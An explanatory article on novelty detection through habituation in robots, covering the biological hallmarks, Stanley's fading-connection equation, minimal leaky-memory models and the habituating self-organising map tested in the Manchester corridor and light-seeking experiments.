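# Novelty detection through habituation in autonomous agents

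## What habituation is and why an agent needs to notice the new

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that fatigue does not explain. The response recovers when the stimulus stops. Biologists have found habituation in sea slugs, cats, humans, plants and single-celled organisms. Engineers have copied it to give robots and other autonomous agents a simple form of novelty detection. The agent's response to familiar things fades, so the responses that remain indicate what is new.

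Habituation is useful to a robot that patrols an office corridor. Nearly all its sonar echoes come from walls, and the robot should ignore them. If somebody opens a door that has so far been shut, the echoes at that spot change, and the robot should notice. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (2000), gave a robot at the University of Manchester this ability. For inspection work, the robot would first learn a stretch of building that people had already checked, then travel further and mark whatever did not match. Ignoring the familiar also saves computation, because only the few new readings need closer processing.

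Living things face a similar trade-off. Gershman (2024) observes in *Habituation as optimal filtering* that defensive responses get in the way of other activities. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched, which hampers photosynthesis, and the pond-dwelling cell *Stentor* contracts when jolted, which interrupts its feeding. Responding to every raindrop or ripple would disrupt these activities too often, and *Mimosa* does reopen its leaflets while the rain is still falling.

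### The hallmarks of habituation

Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, illustrate habituation with a cat. A bell rings and the cat turns its head. When the bell rings repeatedly, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn towards the bell as it did at the start.

In 1966 R. F. Thompson and W. A. Spencer reviewed experiments of this kind and listed nine regularities, which gave researchers a common test for habituation across organisms. A group of specialists met in August 2007 to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) presents the revised list, which changed little and added a tenth item, long-term habituation. Thompson was one of the paper's fourteen authors, as was Marsland, who worked on the corridor robot.

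| Hallmark | What an observer sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Decrement | Repetition weakens the response until it levels off |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | The response returns after a period without the stimulus |
| 3. Potentiation | After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further |
| 4. Frequency sensitivity | Closely spaced stimuli make the response fall faster or further, and recover sooner |
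| 5. Intensity sensitivity | Weak stimuli lose their effect more readily; very strong ones may keep it |
| 6. Subliminal accumulation | Extra repetitions still count after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | A different stimulus still draws a response |
| 8. Dishabituation | After a different, usually strong, stimulus, the original one draws a response again |
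| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | The interrupting stimulus restores less of the response each time |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Some schedules of stimulation have effects that last hours, days or weeks |

In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) turn the verbal list into inequalities and treat only decrement and spontaneous recovery as necessary. Let y[k] be the peak response to presentation number k of a regularly repeated stimulus. Decrement means that y[k+1] ≤ y[k] throughout, with a strict fall over the first presentations. Spontaneous recovery means that, after some number m of skipped presentations, the response exceeds its earlier level, so y[k+m+1] > y[k]. Responses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, then a pause, then 0.7 satisfy both conditions. The revised wording, which Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) reproduce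 in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, requires only partial recovery.

A tired muscle would also pass these two tests, because it weakens with use and recovers with rest. Stimulus specificity rules out muscle fatigue, because a cat with a tired neck would not turn briskly towards a whistle. The ear cells that respond to the bell's pitch could still have stopped working while those for the whistle had not. Dishabituation is evidence against this, because a passing mouse restores the response to the bell but would not restore an exhausted ear. Davis and Egger add direct evidence from electrical recordings at the first relay of the auditory pathway in the brain, where the bell goes on producing the same activity after the animal has stopped turning its head.

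Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, showed the whole pattern in people. They played 24 students ten identical tones, one tone of a different pitch, and then the first tone again, all 13 to 15 seconds apart, and measured the brief rise in skin conductance after each one. The rise shrank over the ten identical tones. It was larger after the different tone, and after the original tone that followed, than it had been after the tenth.

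Steiner and Barry count a decline as habituation only if the response to a changed stimulus and dishabituation both appear, which is stricter than the rule of Smart and colleagues. The strict rule suits animals because experimenters have to infer their inner workings. A robot's designer can read the cause of the decline in the program, so the two necessary hallmarks are enough for an artificial detector. Many such detectors have no dishabituation. Some robotics papers also use "dishabituation" in another sense. In *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* (2000), Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro use it for the recovery that follows when a stimulus disappears, which Rankin and colleagues call spontaneous recovery.

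Researchers agree on the hallmarks of habituation but not on their cause, as Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) note in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. Dishabituation, for example, has competing explanations. One is that the mouse raises the cat's general arousal, which strengthens every response, including the response to the bell. Another is that the mouse disrupts the habituation itself. Steiner and Barry favour disruption because the size of the dishabituation in their data did not correlate significantly with the rise in arousal (correlations of 0.21 and 0.17). With only 24 participants, though, their study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

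The hallmarks also depend on when one measures the response. Weak, closely spaced stimuli produce a steeper decline during repetition. But when Davis and Wagner later tested all their animals with the same stimulus, those that had heard the strong sounds showed the greater loss of response, and Davis found the same for widely spaced sounds. The response during repetition can therefore differ from the lasting change, and a designer who copies habituation has to decide which of them the detector should report.

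### Four meanings of "new"

The simplest meaning of *new* is *never seen before*. When the door in the corridor opens for the first time, the robot gets back echoes unlike any it has received before.

Marsland and colleagues also built a version of their detector that forgets, so it responds to things it has not seen lately. After it had learned the corridor with the door closed, they trained it with the door open. After each training session, they shut the door and checked the response. The closed door was familiar at first, but it drew a stronger response at each check because the robot had gone so long without learning from it.

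A thing can also be new in the sense of being *rare*. Suppose a cleaner crosses the robot's path once a week. A detector whose habituation never fades will eventually stop flagging the cleaner, however long the gaps between visits. If the response recovers fully between visits, the detector will flag every one. Rarity depends on how often something happens over the long run rather than how recently it last happened. The cleaner is still a rare sight a minute after passing, and a closed door can be a common sight even though the robot may not have seen one for a month.

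Machine learning researchers usually call an input novel if it is *outside the training distribution*, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The training distribution is the process that produced the examples a model learned from. For example, a fault detector learns from recordings of a machine in good order. When a bearing cracks, the vibrations no longer come from the process that produced those recordings. Marsland and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop for this formulation. Novelty in this sense does not depend on time, so the hundredth recording of the cracked bearing is as far outside the training distribution as the first, whereas a habituating detector would have stopped responding long before. Conversely, a new scan of a familiar wall is well inside the distribution, even though its 16 sonar readings may never have occurred in exactly that combination.

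All four meanings leave open where the agent must have encountered the thing. A chair that is familiar in an office is odd in a stairwell. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals can habituate to a stimulus in one setting and respond to it again in another. But *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) describes a study of mice in which long-term habituation to startling sounds carried over between contexts.

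Something can be novel in any of these senses without being dangerous. An unfamiliar sound may come from a predator or from food, and animals need to detect novelty for both reasons. The odd tone in Steiner and Barry's experiment was harmless. Familiar things can also do harm, and an agent may stop responding to a hazard it has met often enough. A novelty detector indicates how an input relates to past inputs. The agent needs other information to decide whether to approach, retreat or call a person.

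### From sensor reading to action

A small light-seeking robot illustrates the five steps by which a habituating detector turns a sensor reading into an action. In *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000), Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro coined the word "neotaxis" for how the robot turns towards new things.

The robot has four light sensors that face in four directions. The program joins the current reading of each sensor to the five readings before it, so that a steady lamp and a flashing lamp produce different inputs. It then compares this input with the detector's model of normality, which is a record of what the detector has learned to treat as familiar. The model has twelve nodes per sensor, each a prototype that stands for a group of similar inputs. The program looks for the node closest to the input, called the winning node.

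The response fades because each node's connection to the output weakens every time the node wins. The connection's current strength is the novelty value of the input, near 1 for something new and near 0 for something familiar. The program ignores any value below a threshold, which the designers set at 0.4. If at least one sensor's value exceeds the threshold, the robot turns towards the light with the highest value, giving priority to any light whose node has never won before.

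Such a system is a novelty filter because it suppresses familiar inputs and passes on unfamiliar ones. It is also an online detector, meaning that it keeps updating its model of normality while in use, whereas a frozen detector stops learning when its training ends. The last step is the easiest to replace. For example, an inspection robot could keep the first four steps but log the location instead of turning.

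### False alarms and misses

A detector can fail by flagging a familiar input (a false alarm) or by not flagging an unfamiliar one (a miss).

The light-seeking robot produced false alarms because each of its sensors had a separate memory. A lamp that had become familiar to the front sensor counted as new when its light fell on the side sensor, and the robot turned unnecessarily. To fix this, the designers made the robot rotate through a full circle at every new stimulus, pausing at each quarter turn, so that all four memories could learn the stimulus.

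A detector can miss something new because its sensors don't pick it up. One wall of the Manchester corridor had a thin crack, which the detector flagged on the first and third runs but not on the second. Sonar picks up such a narrow gap only at certain speeds and positions. Memory can also cause errors. If the memory has a fixed number of nodes and all of them are in use, a new input may be matched to a node that already represents something familiar, so the detector responds only weakly to it. Or the new input may overwrite an old prototype, which causes a false alarm when the old stimulus returns.

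Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Because most of what an agent meets is familiar, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The corridor robot took a reading about every 10 cm, or about 100 readings in a 10-metre run. If an opened door affects three of them and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about five false alarms and at most three correct ones.

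Whether a novelty detector has made an error depends on what "new" means. The forgetful robot's response to the closed door was a mistake if its task was to find things it had never seen, but correct if the task was to find things it had not seen lately. A novelty detector's error rate therefore means little until someone specifies which task they want it to do.

### Origins

The idea of detection by comparison comes from research on the orienting reflex, in which an animal turns its head and pricks its ears at something unexpected. Ivan Pavlov called it the "what-is-it reflex". In the 1960s the Russian physiologist E. N. Sokolov proposed that the brain builds a neuronal model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new stimulus with it. The animal orients only when the two differ, and the response grows with the mismatch. Sokolov's *Orienting Reflex Habituation* describes this model as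 a filter with many dimensions that adjusts itself to whatever keeps recurring, and reports that people habituate to the meaning of a stimulus as well as to its colour, place or duration.

Kohonen and Oja (1976) expressed the idea mathematically in *Fast adaptive formation of orthogonalizing filters and associative memory*. Their novelty filter removes from an input everything that a combination of stored patterns can reproduce, and the remainder is the new part. Later researchers built other neural networks to detect novelty, but trained most of them in advance on previously collected data.

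In the Manchester papers of 2000, learning moved onto the robot, which updated its model of normality as it drove. Marsland and colleagues divided Sokolov's scheme into a clustering network, which recognises the stimulus, and a fading connection, which records how familiar the stimulus has become. They modelled the fading with an equation that J. C. Stanley had published in 1976 to describe habituation at a synapse.

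## How one response fades and recovers

The Manchester robots stored the familiarity of a stimulus in the strength of a single connection. Stanley's equation describes how that strength changes:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

The variable y is the strength of the connection, which the robots used directly as the novelty value. Before any stimulus arrives, y equals y₀. The stimulus S is 1 while present and 0 while absent, and dy/dt is the rate at which y changes. The term −S pushes y down for as long as the stimulus lasts. The term α(y₀ − y) pulls y back towards y₀, and pulls harder the further y has fallen. α sets the strength of this pull, and τ sets the time scale of the whole process.

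Suppose that y starts at y₀ and that a stimulus of constant strength S begins at time 0. The solution is then

y(t) = y₀ − (S/α)(1 − e^(−αt/τ))

The value falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off at y₀ − S/α.

Marsland and colleagues set y₀ to 1 and α to 1.05. They used τ = 3.33 for the winning node and τ = 14.3 for its neighbours in the network, which represent similar inputs and should become only slightly familiar. If each presentation lasts one unit of time, the equation gives these values:

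| Time units | Fading, τ = 3.33 | Fading, τ = 14.3 | Recovering, τ = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The winning node's value drops below 0.4, the light-seeking robot's threshold, after the fourth presentation. It settles at 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.048. A program that uses one approximate step per presentation instead of the exact solution gets slightly different values, such as 0.70 rather than 0.74 after the first presentation.

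The table also shows that a larger τ makes the response fade more slowly. According to the caption of the equation's graph in the corridor paper, a larger τ instead speeds up both learning and forgetting. This must be a mistake, because in the paper's text the winning node has the smaller τ so that it habituates quickly.

With S = 1, setting α to 1.05 makes the response level off just above zero. Wang (1994) points out in *A Neural Model of Synaptic Plasticity Underlying Short-term and Long-term Habituation* that y becomes negative if S is too large compared with α. The formula also implies that the response to a stronger stimulus fades further, whereas animals habituate more readily to weak stimuli. This mismatch doesn't affect the corridor robot because S is 1 for every winning node, however strong the echo.

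### Recovery at the same speed

When the stimulus stops, S is 0 and the solution becomes

y(t) = y₀ − (y₀ − y₁)e^(−αt/τ)

where y₁ is the value at the moment the stimulus stopped. Both Wang and Marsland and colleagues describe τ as the constant for habituation and α as the constant for recovery. But the same ratio, α/τ, appears in both exponents, so the response recovers at exactly the rate at which it faded. With the robot's settings, a fully habituated response passes 0.5 after about two time units and reaches 0.96 after ten.

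This is far too fast for a robot that takes a reading every 10 cm. A doorway would have regained half its novelty by the time the robot had driven 20 cm past it. In the corridor experiments, Marsland and colleagues switched forgetting off by updating only the connections of the winning node and its neighbours.

Adjusting τ or α alone cannot make a filter learn quickly and forget slowly. For a response to take 200 time units to recover halfway, τ would have to be about 326, and the response would then need about 490 presentations, instead of five, to fall to 0.24. Lowering α also slows recovery, but it lowers the level at which the response settles, and at α = 0.5 y would fall to −1. The filter therefore needs a separate time constant for forgetting, such as τ = 3.33 while the stimulus is present and τ = 326 while it is absent.

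### A minimal model: gate, memory and readout

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, looked for the simplest system that has the two necessary hallmarks of habituation, decrement and spontaneous recovery. They built it in three steps.

The first step is a gate that multiplies the input u by a receptivity σ, between 0 and 1, to give the response y = uσ. Here y is the response itself, not the strength of a connection. If σ only decays with time, each pulse of input produces a weaker response than the last. But σ keeps decaying after the pulses stop, so the response never recovers.

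The second step makes the gate depend on recent input instead of the clock. A memory x fills while the input is present and leaks all the time:

dx/dt = βu − λx

The constant β sets how fast the memory fills, and λ sets how fast it leaks. (Smart and colleagues write the leak rate as α, which is not the same as Stanley's α.) The memory is a weighted sum of past inputs, where an input from t time units ago has weight βe^(−λt).

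The third step is a nonlinear readout that converts the memory x into a receptivity σ. Smart and colleagues use σ = 1/(1 + x^N), where N is at least 1. The whole input gets through when the memory is empty, but almost none of it does when the memory is full. The exact formula matters little as long as receptivity falls as the memory fills.

One of their simulations used λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and N = 2, with five pulses of height 5, each lasting 0.2 time units, at intervals of one time unit. The formulas give receptivities of 1.00, 0.83, 0.57, 0.39 and 0.29 at the start of the five pulses. After a rest of ten periods, receptivity recovers to 0.67, but it falls to 0.46 by the start of the second pulse in the new series, compared with 0.83 in the first. The model shows potentiation, the faster decline after earlier rounds of habituation, but only because the memory had not emptied. After a long enough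 rest, the second series would be identical to the first.

The leak makes recovery spontaneous. In their 2026 review, Smart and colleagues describe nickel oxides whose electrical response weakens with repeated exposure to hydrogen. Some of these materials show this decrement without spontaneous recovery. Their response does not return during the experiment after the hydrogen stops, and experimenters have to restore it, for instance with a pulse of ozone.

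Stanley's equation contains the same leaky memory. Let x = y₀ − y, the amount by which the connection has weakened. Substituting this into Stanley's equation gives

dx/dt = (1/τ)S − (α/τ)x

which is the memory equation with β = 1/τ and λ = α/τ. The receptivity is then y₀ − x, a straight line instead of a curve. For a robot that takes readings at regular intervals, the arithmetic is simple. With the settings for the winning node, each time unit keeps 73% of the memory and adds 0.26 if the stimulus is present.

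The memory can also be a physical component. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *A minimal dynamical system and analog circuit for non-associative learning*, designed a circuit in which a capacitor stores recent input as a voltage. A diode passes only the part of the incoming voltage that exceeds the stored voltage by a certain margin. In simulation, the output shrank over a series of 0.1-second pulses one second apart and returned to its first level after a pause of about 15 seconds. With other component values, four pulses reduced the output to zero. Further pulses had no visible effect but kept charging the capacitor, so near-complete recovery took about 19 periods instead of 14. A switch that discharges the capacitor erases the memory and so produces dishabituation, in which the next pulse gets its full response.

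The model also describes real behaviour fairly well. Smart and colleagues report in their review that Boon and colleagues fitted a three-parameter version to individual fruit flies, which jump when the light suddenly goes off. Boon's group recorded 1,050 trials per fly, and the fitted parameters differed between flies but were stable over weeks. The review notes that a good fit does not show that a fly's nervous system contains a variable like x.

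### Why a linear system cannot habituate

The readout in the third step has to be nonlinear. A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone. It is time-invariant if delaying the input only delays the response. In their paper on the circuit, Smart and colleagues proved that no linear time-invariant system can habituate if its output is never negative.

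The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that such a system responds to three regular pulses with 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the same three pulses start three periods later, time invariance requires responses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 in periods four to six. Together, the two series make one series of six pulses. By linearity, the response in period four is 1.0 plus whatever is left of the response to the first series, which cannot be negative. The fourth response is therefore at least 1.0, but habituation requires it to be smaller than the first, which was 1.0.

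The proof requires that the output is never negative. In their review, Smart and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring, with its velocity as the output. This system is linear, yet with strong enough damping the peak velocity falls from push to push. The weight is still moving backwards when the next push arrives, so what is left of the earlier response is negative and reduces the new one. The condition holds for firing rates and chemical concentrations, which cannot fall below zero, and for a novelty value that runs from 0 to 1.

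The response in Stanley's model is nonlinear, even though his equation contains no products or powers of y and S. The equation describes only the strength of the connection. The response is the stimulus multiplied by that strength, which the stimulus also reduces. Doubling the stimulus therefore less than doubles the response once the connection has begun to weaken.

Another apparent exception is *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, which reproduces decrement and recovery in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* with two linear equations whose parameters switch between values. This switching makes the system nonlinear if it depends on the stimulus, or time-varying if it depends only on time. The same is true of a novelty filter that uses one constant for learning and another for forgetting.

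### Habituation and adaptation

People often use "adaptation" for any response that wears off, as when one stops noticing the hum of a fan. Control engineers and systems biologists use the narrower term "perfect adaptation" when a system's output returns to its resting level while a constant input continues. Habituation instead concerns how the peak response changes over a series of separate stimuli.

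Many systems both adapt and habituate, but Smart and colleagues show in their review that neither property implies the other. The weight on the spring always adapts, because under a constant push it comes to rest in a new position and its velocity returns to zero. With weak damping, though, it keeps swinging between repeated pushes, and some pushes arrive while it is already moving forwards. The peaks in its velocity then rise and fall instead of declining steadily, so the system adapts without habituating.

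A second example, a chemical feedback circuit called antithetic integral control, has an output that is never negative. Two kinds of molecule in the circuit remove each other, and the output settles at the same level for any constant input. In the simulation, the response to repeated pulses declines steadily when the molecules remove each other slowly (a rate constant of 0.5), but not when they do so quickly (a rate constant of 16).

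The minimal model does the reverse, habituating without adapting perfectly. With the constants used above, a constant input of 1 fills the memory to 5, and the output settles at 1/26, or about 0.04. Stanley's equation leaves a similar remainder of 0.048. Marsland and colleagues had to subtract this remainder from every reading before adding up the novelty the robot had found on a run, because otherwise a long, entirely familiar corridor would have appeared to contain some novelty. Testing a filter only with a constant input does not show whether its response to repeated stimuli will fade.

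### Recovery that depends on the rate of stimulation

Animals habituate faster when stimuli are closely spaced, and they also recover sooner. Staddon and Higa (1996), in *Multiple time scales in simple habituation*, call this combination rate sensitivity.

A single leaky memory reproduces the deeper fall in response that animals show when stimuli come in quick succession, but not their faster recovery afterwards. The memory has little time to leak between closely spaced stimuli, so it fills further and the response falls lower. It then leaks at the same rate λ whatever the earlier spacing, so a fuller memory takes longer to empty and the response recovers later. Changing the readout does not help, because the readout does not affect how fast the memory empties.

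Staddon and Higa solved this by connecting two units in series, so that the first unit's output is the second's input. Their model accounted in detail for a large set of data from nematode worms. In Smart and colleagues' version, the first unit's memory leaks at a rate of 0.2 and the second's at 0.02. Frequent stimuli keep the first memory full, so little gets through to the second. When stimuli are further apart, the first memory partly empties between them, and more of each stimulus reaches the second.

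The effect is large enough to outweigh the smaller number of stimuli. With very short pulses and the constants that Smart and colleagues used (β = 1 for the first unit, N = 2), the first memory passes on about 4% of each pulse if the pulses are one time unit apart, and about 48% if they are five apart, once it has settled into a regular cycle. The slow memory therefore receives about two and a half times as much per unit of time from the sparser series.

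When the stimuli stop, the first memory soon empties and the slow one determines the rest of the recovery. The slow memory holds little after a rapid series, so the response returns sooner than after a spaced one. A robot with two such units would quickly forget a burst of identical readings from one spot, but it would stay used to something it had met at intervals over a long period.

Chemical models lead to a similar conclusion. In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) found reaction networks that show all the single-stimulus hallmarks. They too obtained rate sensitivity by connecting simpler networks in series, and attribute it to the different speeds of the slow memory variables. Smart and colleagues add in the 2024 paper on minimal models that only the faster recovery requires the series connection, since one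 unit is enough for the faster decline.

### Long-term habituation

Two fixed leak rates still cannot explain habituation that becomes more durable with training. Jörg-Peter Ewert showed toads a moving dummy of their prey until they had almost stopped turning towards it. He repeated this many times, with breaks of one minute, five minutes or 24 hours between sessions. The number of turns per session fell roughly exponentially.

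As Wang shows, Stanley's equation cannot produce this result. Each session ends when the response reaches the same low value, and a break of fixed length always restores it to the same higher value. After the first session, all the others should therefore be identical. Wang's model adds a second variable, z, which controls how fast the response recovers:

τ dy/dt = αz(y₀ − y) − βyS

dz/dt = γz(z − 1)S

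The first equation differs from Stanley's in two ways. The stimulus term now includes y, so the stimulus pushes y down less as y falls, and y can no longer become negative. The recovery term includes z, which changes only while the stimulus is present. It starts just below 1, stays high for some time, then drops quickly and levels off near 0, at a speed that γ controls. The response recovers quickly during a break early in training, but slowly after many sessions.

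With the same constants that had reproduced earlier single-session data, Wang's model came close to the toads' results for all three break lengths over 15 sessions. It also predicted a curve for 40-minute breaks that agreed with Ewert's preliminary observations. The fit was weakest for the 24-hour breaks, where habituation wore off more slowly in the model than in the toads during the later sessions. Wang also tried a z that decays exponentially, but it fitted the data less well.

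Marsland and colleagues knew of an earlier model of this kind but chose Stanley's because it was simpler. Wang's model would let a robot forget a passing object quickly and remember a permanent one for a long time. But z can only fall, so once the response to a stimulus has become slow to recover, it stays slow, even if the robot does not meet that stimulus again for years. A robot whose surroundings change would need another rule to raise z again.

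## A map of familiar stimuli with fading connections

A single fading connection cannot distinguish between stimuli. If the corridor robot had only one, a few metres of wall would bring its novelty value down to 0.05, and an open door would then score 0.05 too. Smart and colleagues suggest giving each kind of stimulus its own input channel and habituating unit, and using the largest output as the response. The wall would weaken only its own unit. But the designer would have to know the kinds of stimulus in advance, and nobody has sorted the robot's sets of 16 sonar readings into walls and doors.

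Marsland and colleagues let the robot form these categories itself. Their detector, the habituating self-organising map, groups similar readings using Teuvo Kohonen's clustering network, the self-organising map. Each node of the map has its own fading connection to a single output.

### From sonar scan to novelty value

The map has 100 nodes in a 10 by 10 grid. Each node stores a prototype of 16 numbers, one per sonar sensor. The program cuts the sonar readings off at about 4 metres, scales them to between 0 and 1, and inverts them so that near objects give high values. It then calculates the distance d between the input v and each prototype w:

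d = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

The sum runs over the 16 sensors, and the node with the smallest d wins.

Because the differences are squared, one large change counts for more than many small ones. Suppose the scale is linear, so a wall half a metre away reads 0.875 and a doorway with nothing in range reads 0. Opening the door then adds about 0.77 to the distance through one sensor, while an error of 0.05 in each of the 16 sensors adds only 0.04 in total. Scans of the same wall therefore tend to activate the same node, and the open door tends to activate a different one.

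The winning node and its eight neighbours in the grid then move towards the input:

wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) + η(vᵢ(t) − wᵢ(t))

The learning rate η is 0.25, so each of these prototypes moves a quarter of the way towards the input. Five identical inputs close 76% of the original gap. Because neighbours move together, nearby nodes come to represent similar scans. Self-organising maps traditionally lower the learning rate and shrink the neighbourhood during training so that the prototypes settle. Marsland and colleagues kept both constant so that the robot would keep learning. As a result, a prototype mostly reflects the last few inputs that moved it.

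The winner's connection gives the novelty value. In a learning run, the program then weakens that connection using Stanley's equation (τ = 3.33), weakens the neighbours' connections more slowly (τ = 14.3) and leaves the others unchanged.

The winner's neighbours habituate too, because one of them may win when the robot passes the same wall at a slightly different angle, and the robot should not then report the wall as completely new. But if the neighbours habituated as fast as the winner, each familiar object would make nine nodes familiar, and the robot might miss a new object that activated one of them.

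As long as nothing is forgotten, the order of events does not matter. Solving Stanley's equation for a node that has won k times and been a neighbour of the winner m times gives

y = 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.73^k × 0.93^m

Two counters per node would therefore do the same job. In their paper on the real-time detector, Marsland and colleagues considered a simple counter but rejected it as biologically implausible and unable to forget. In the same paper, they set S to the distance d instead of 1. Taken literally, this would mean a perfect match (d = 0) does not weaken the connection, so S = 1 is safer to copy.

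A later variant does use a counter. In *Spatial Habituating Self Organizing Map*, Miskon, Sobran and colleagues (2015) simulated a small robot that drove back and forth past a row of boxes. After 18 training runs, 34% of the nodes had not habituated, partly because similar nodes competed for the same inputs. When the program also habituated the nodes most similar to the winning node, the figure fell to 25%.

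### The corridor experiment

Marsland and colleagues tested their filter on a Nomad 200, a wheeled robot with one ring of 16 infrared sensors and another of 16 sonar sensors. The robot used the infrared sensors to follow the right-hand wall, and the filter took its input from the sonar sensors. The filter received about 100 smoothed sonar scans in each 10-metre run. An experimenter then steered the robot back to the start.

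Learning runs alternated with non-learning runs, in which the filter still output novelty values but its prototypes and connections stayed fixed. The experimenters subtracted the constant remainder of 0.048 from the novelty value of each reading, then added up the results for each run. A run in which every input activated an unused node would total about 95.

Corridors A and B were on the same floor. Both were 1.7 metres wide, with breezeblock walls and wooden doors. Corridor C, on the floor below, was 2.1 metres wide, with smooth brick on one side, glass on the other and display boards that the sonar could detect. The filter entered both B and C with what it had learned in A. Learning runs are marked L:

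| Run | A | A with a door open | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 L | 1.44 | 3.38 | 9.68 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 1.45 L | 1.18 L | 2.56 L |
| 3 | 1.34 L | 0.37 | 1.21 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.14 L | 0.87 L | 0.98 L |
| 5 | 0.52 L | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Control | – | – | 27.09 | 27.75 |

In corridor A, everything was new at first, but the filter habituated to plain wall within a short distance. Doorways took longer because the robot encountered them less often and from many different angles. By the sixth run, no reading scored above 0.12.

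The experimenters then opened a door and put a cardboard box in the doorway to keep the robot from driving through. The box was tall enough for the infrared sensors to detect but too low for the sonar. The total rose from 0.30 to 1.44 and the highest single value from 0.12 to 0.65. The only burst of novelty came at the door, which is better evidence than the size of the response. The burst began slightly before the robot reached the doorway and ended slightly after, because the sonar also picks up what lies ahead and behind. The open door became familiar after two learning runs.

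In corridor B, the filter responded strongly only at the first door on the right. The experimenters inspected it and found that it was set deeper into the wall than the doors in A. In corridor C, the strongest responses came from a deeply inset doorway and from the posters at the far end. The filter did not flag a crack in C's wall that resembled a crack in A.

The filter's input does not include the robot's position, so something familiar in one place is familiar everywhere. The filter can therefore detect new kinds of object, but not an ordinary doorway where there should be a wall. Miskon and colleagues added position to the input so that it could, and their simulated robot flagged two new boxes at the right places. But with a high learning rate, the stored positions drifted along with the rest of the prototypes and left a stretch of the route without any node.

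### What the controls show

A filter might give low values in any corridor simply because it has already had some training, so the totals for B and C need a comparison. For the control, the experimenters steered the robot around a large open area, first close to a wall, then out into the middle and back, and tested the resulting filter once in each corridor. Its totals were 27.09 in B and 27.75 in C. The totals after training in corridor A were 88% lower in B and 65% lower in C, so the filter had learned something about corridors that carried over, and more of it applied to B, the corridor similar to A.

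Marsland and colleagues conclude that the filter found no similarity between the open area and corridor C. But 27.75 is less than a third of the possible 95, so the control filter must have matched much of the corridor to nodes it had already used. This is not surprising, since the robot had also driven along a wall.

The controls also don't show how much of the difference comes from the amount of training. The paper does not report how many readings the control filter was trained on. If it was trained on fewer than the corridor A filter, more of its nodes would have been unused, and it would have given higher values everywhere. The highest single values suggest that this contributed to some of the difference. The control filter reached 1.00 in both corridors, which only an unused node can produce. The corridor A filter never exceeded 0.65 for the open door, corridor B or corridor C.

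According to the formula, a node has a value of 0.65 after winning once and being a neighbour twice, and roughly the same value after being a neighbour six or seven times without winning. Either way, the filter treated nothing in the three tests as completely new. The highest value also could not distinguish one open door from an unfamiliar corridor, though the total could. But the total combines how new the readings were with how many of them were new.

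The first total for corridor A, 9.17, is not comparable with the others because it comes from a learning run, in which the filter habituated as the robot drove. The first runs in B and C were non-learning runs. The totals of 9.17 and 9.68 therefore don't show that corridor C was as new to the trained filter as corridor A had been to the untrained one.

The experiment consists of one sequence of runs per corridor, one opened door and one control run each for B and C. It shows that the filter can work on a real robot with noisy sonar, but not how often it gives false alarms or misses something new. The table gives some idea of how much the runs vary. In corridor C, the total rose from 2.56 in a learning run to 3.06 in the next run, although learning can only weaken the connections. The robot must have taken a slightly different path, or the prototypes had moved so that different nodes won.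 This rise of 0.50 is almost half the effect of opening the door. The corridors were also empty and unchanging during each run, so the results don't show how the filter would perform in a building with people walking through it.

### Turning towards the newest light

In the companion study, Marsland and colleagues used the same kind of filter to steer the small light-seeking robot. Its microcontroller had so little memory that each sensor's map was a ring of twelve nodes.

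The robot began in featureless surroundings. When a steady light came on, the robot turned towards it, then towards a slowly flashing light, and then towards a faster one. The experimenters then switched the steady light off. A version of the filter that forgets classed the missing light as new, and the robot turned back to where that light had been. The robot did not respond when the filter had no forgetting.

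In two further experiments, the robot first saw a steady light and a slowly flashing one, and then a copy of one of them. With or without forgetting, it turned towards the copy only if its light fell on a different sensor.

The designers also compared three ways of sorting the inputs:

- The self-organising map worked as in the corridor, except that each node had only two neighbours.
- K-means clustering moved only the winning prototype and had no neighbours.
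- The temporal Kohonen map, which Chappell and Taylor proposed in 1993, gave each node a fading memory of its own activity. At each step a node kept 40% of its previous activity and added an amount that depended on how well it matched the current input, so the last two or three winners influenced the next.

All three produced the same turns in the main experiments, but the self-organising map took longer to give consistent output for a new light. The pattern in the six-reading input window changes as a flashing light moves through it. For example, a light that is on for two readings and off for two produces the windows 110011, 100110, 001100 and 011001 in turn. The first and third differ in every position, so a single flashing light may need several of the twelve nodes. The temporal map needed only the latest reading because its nodes retained information about recent readings.

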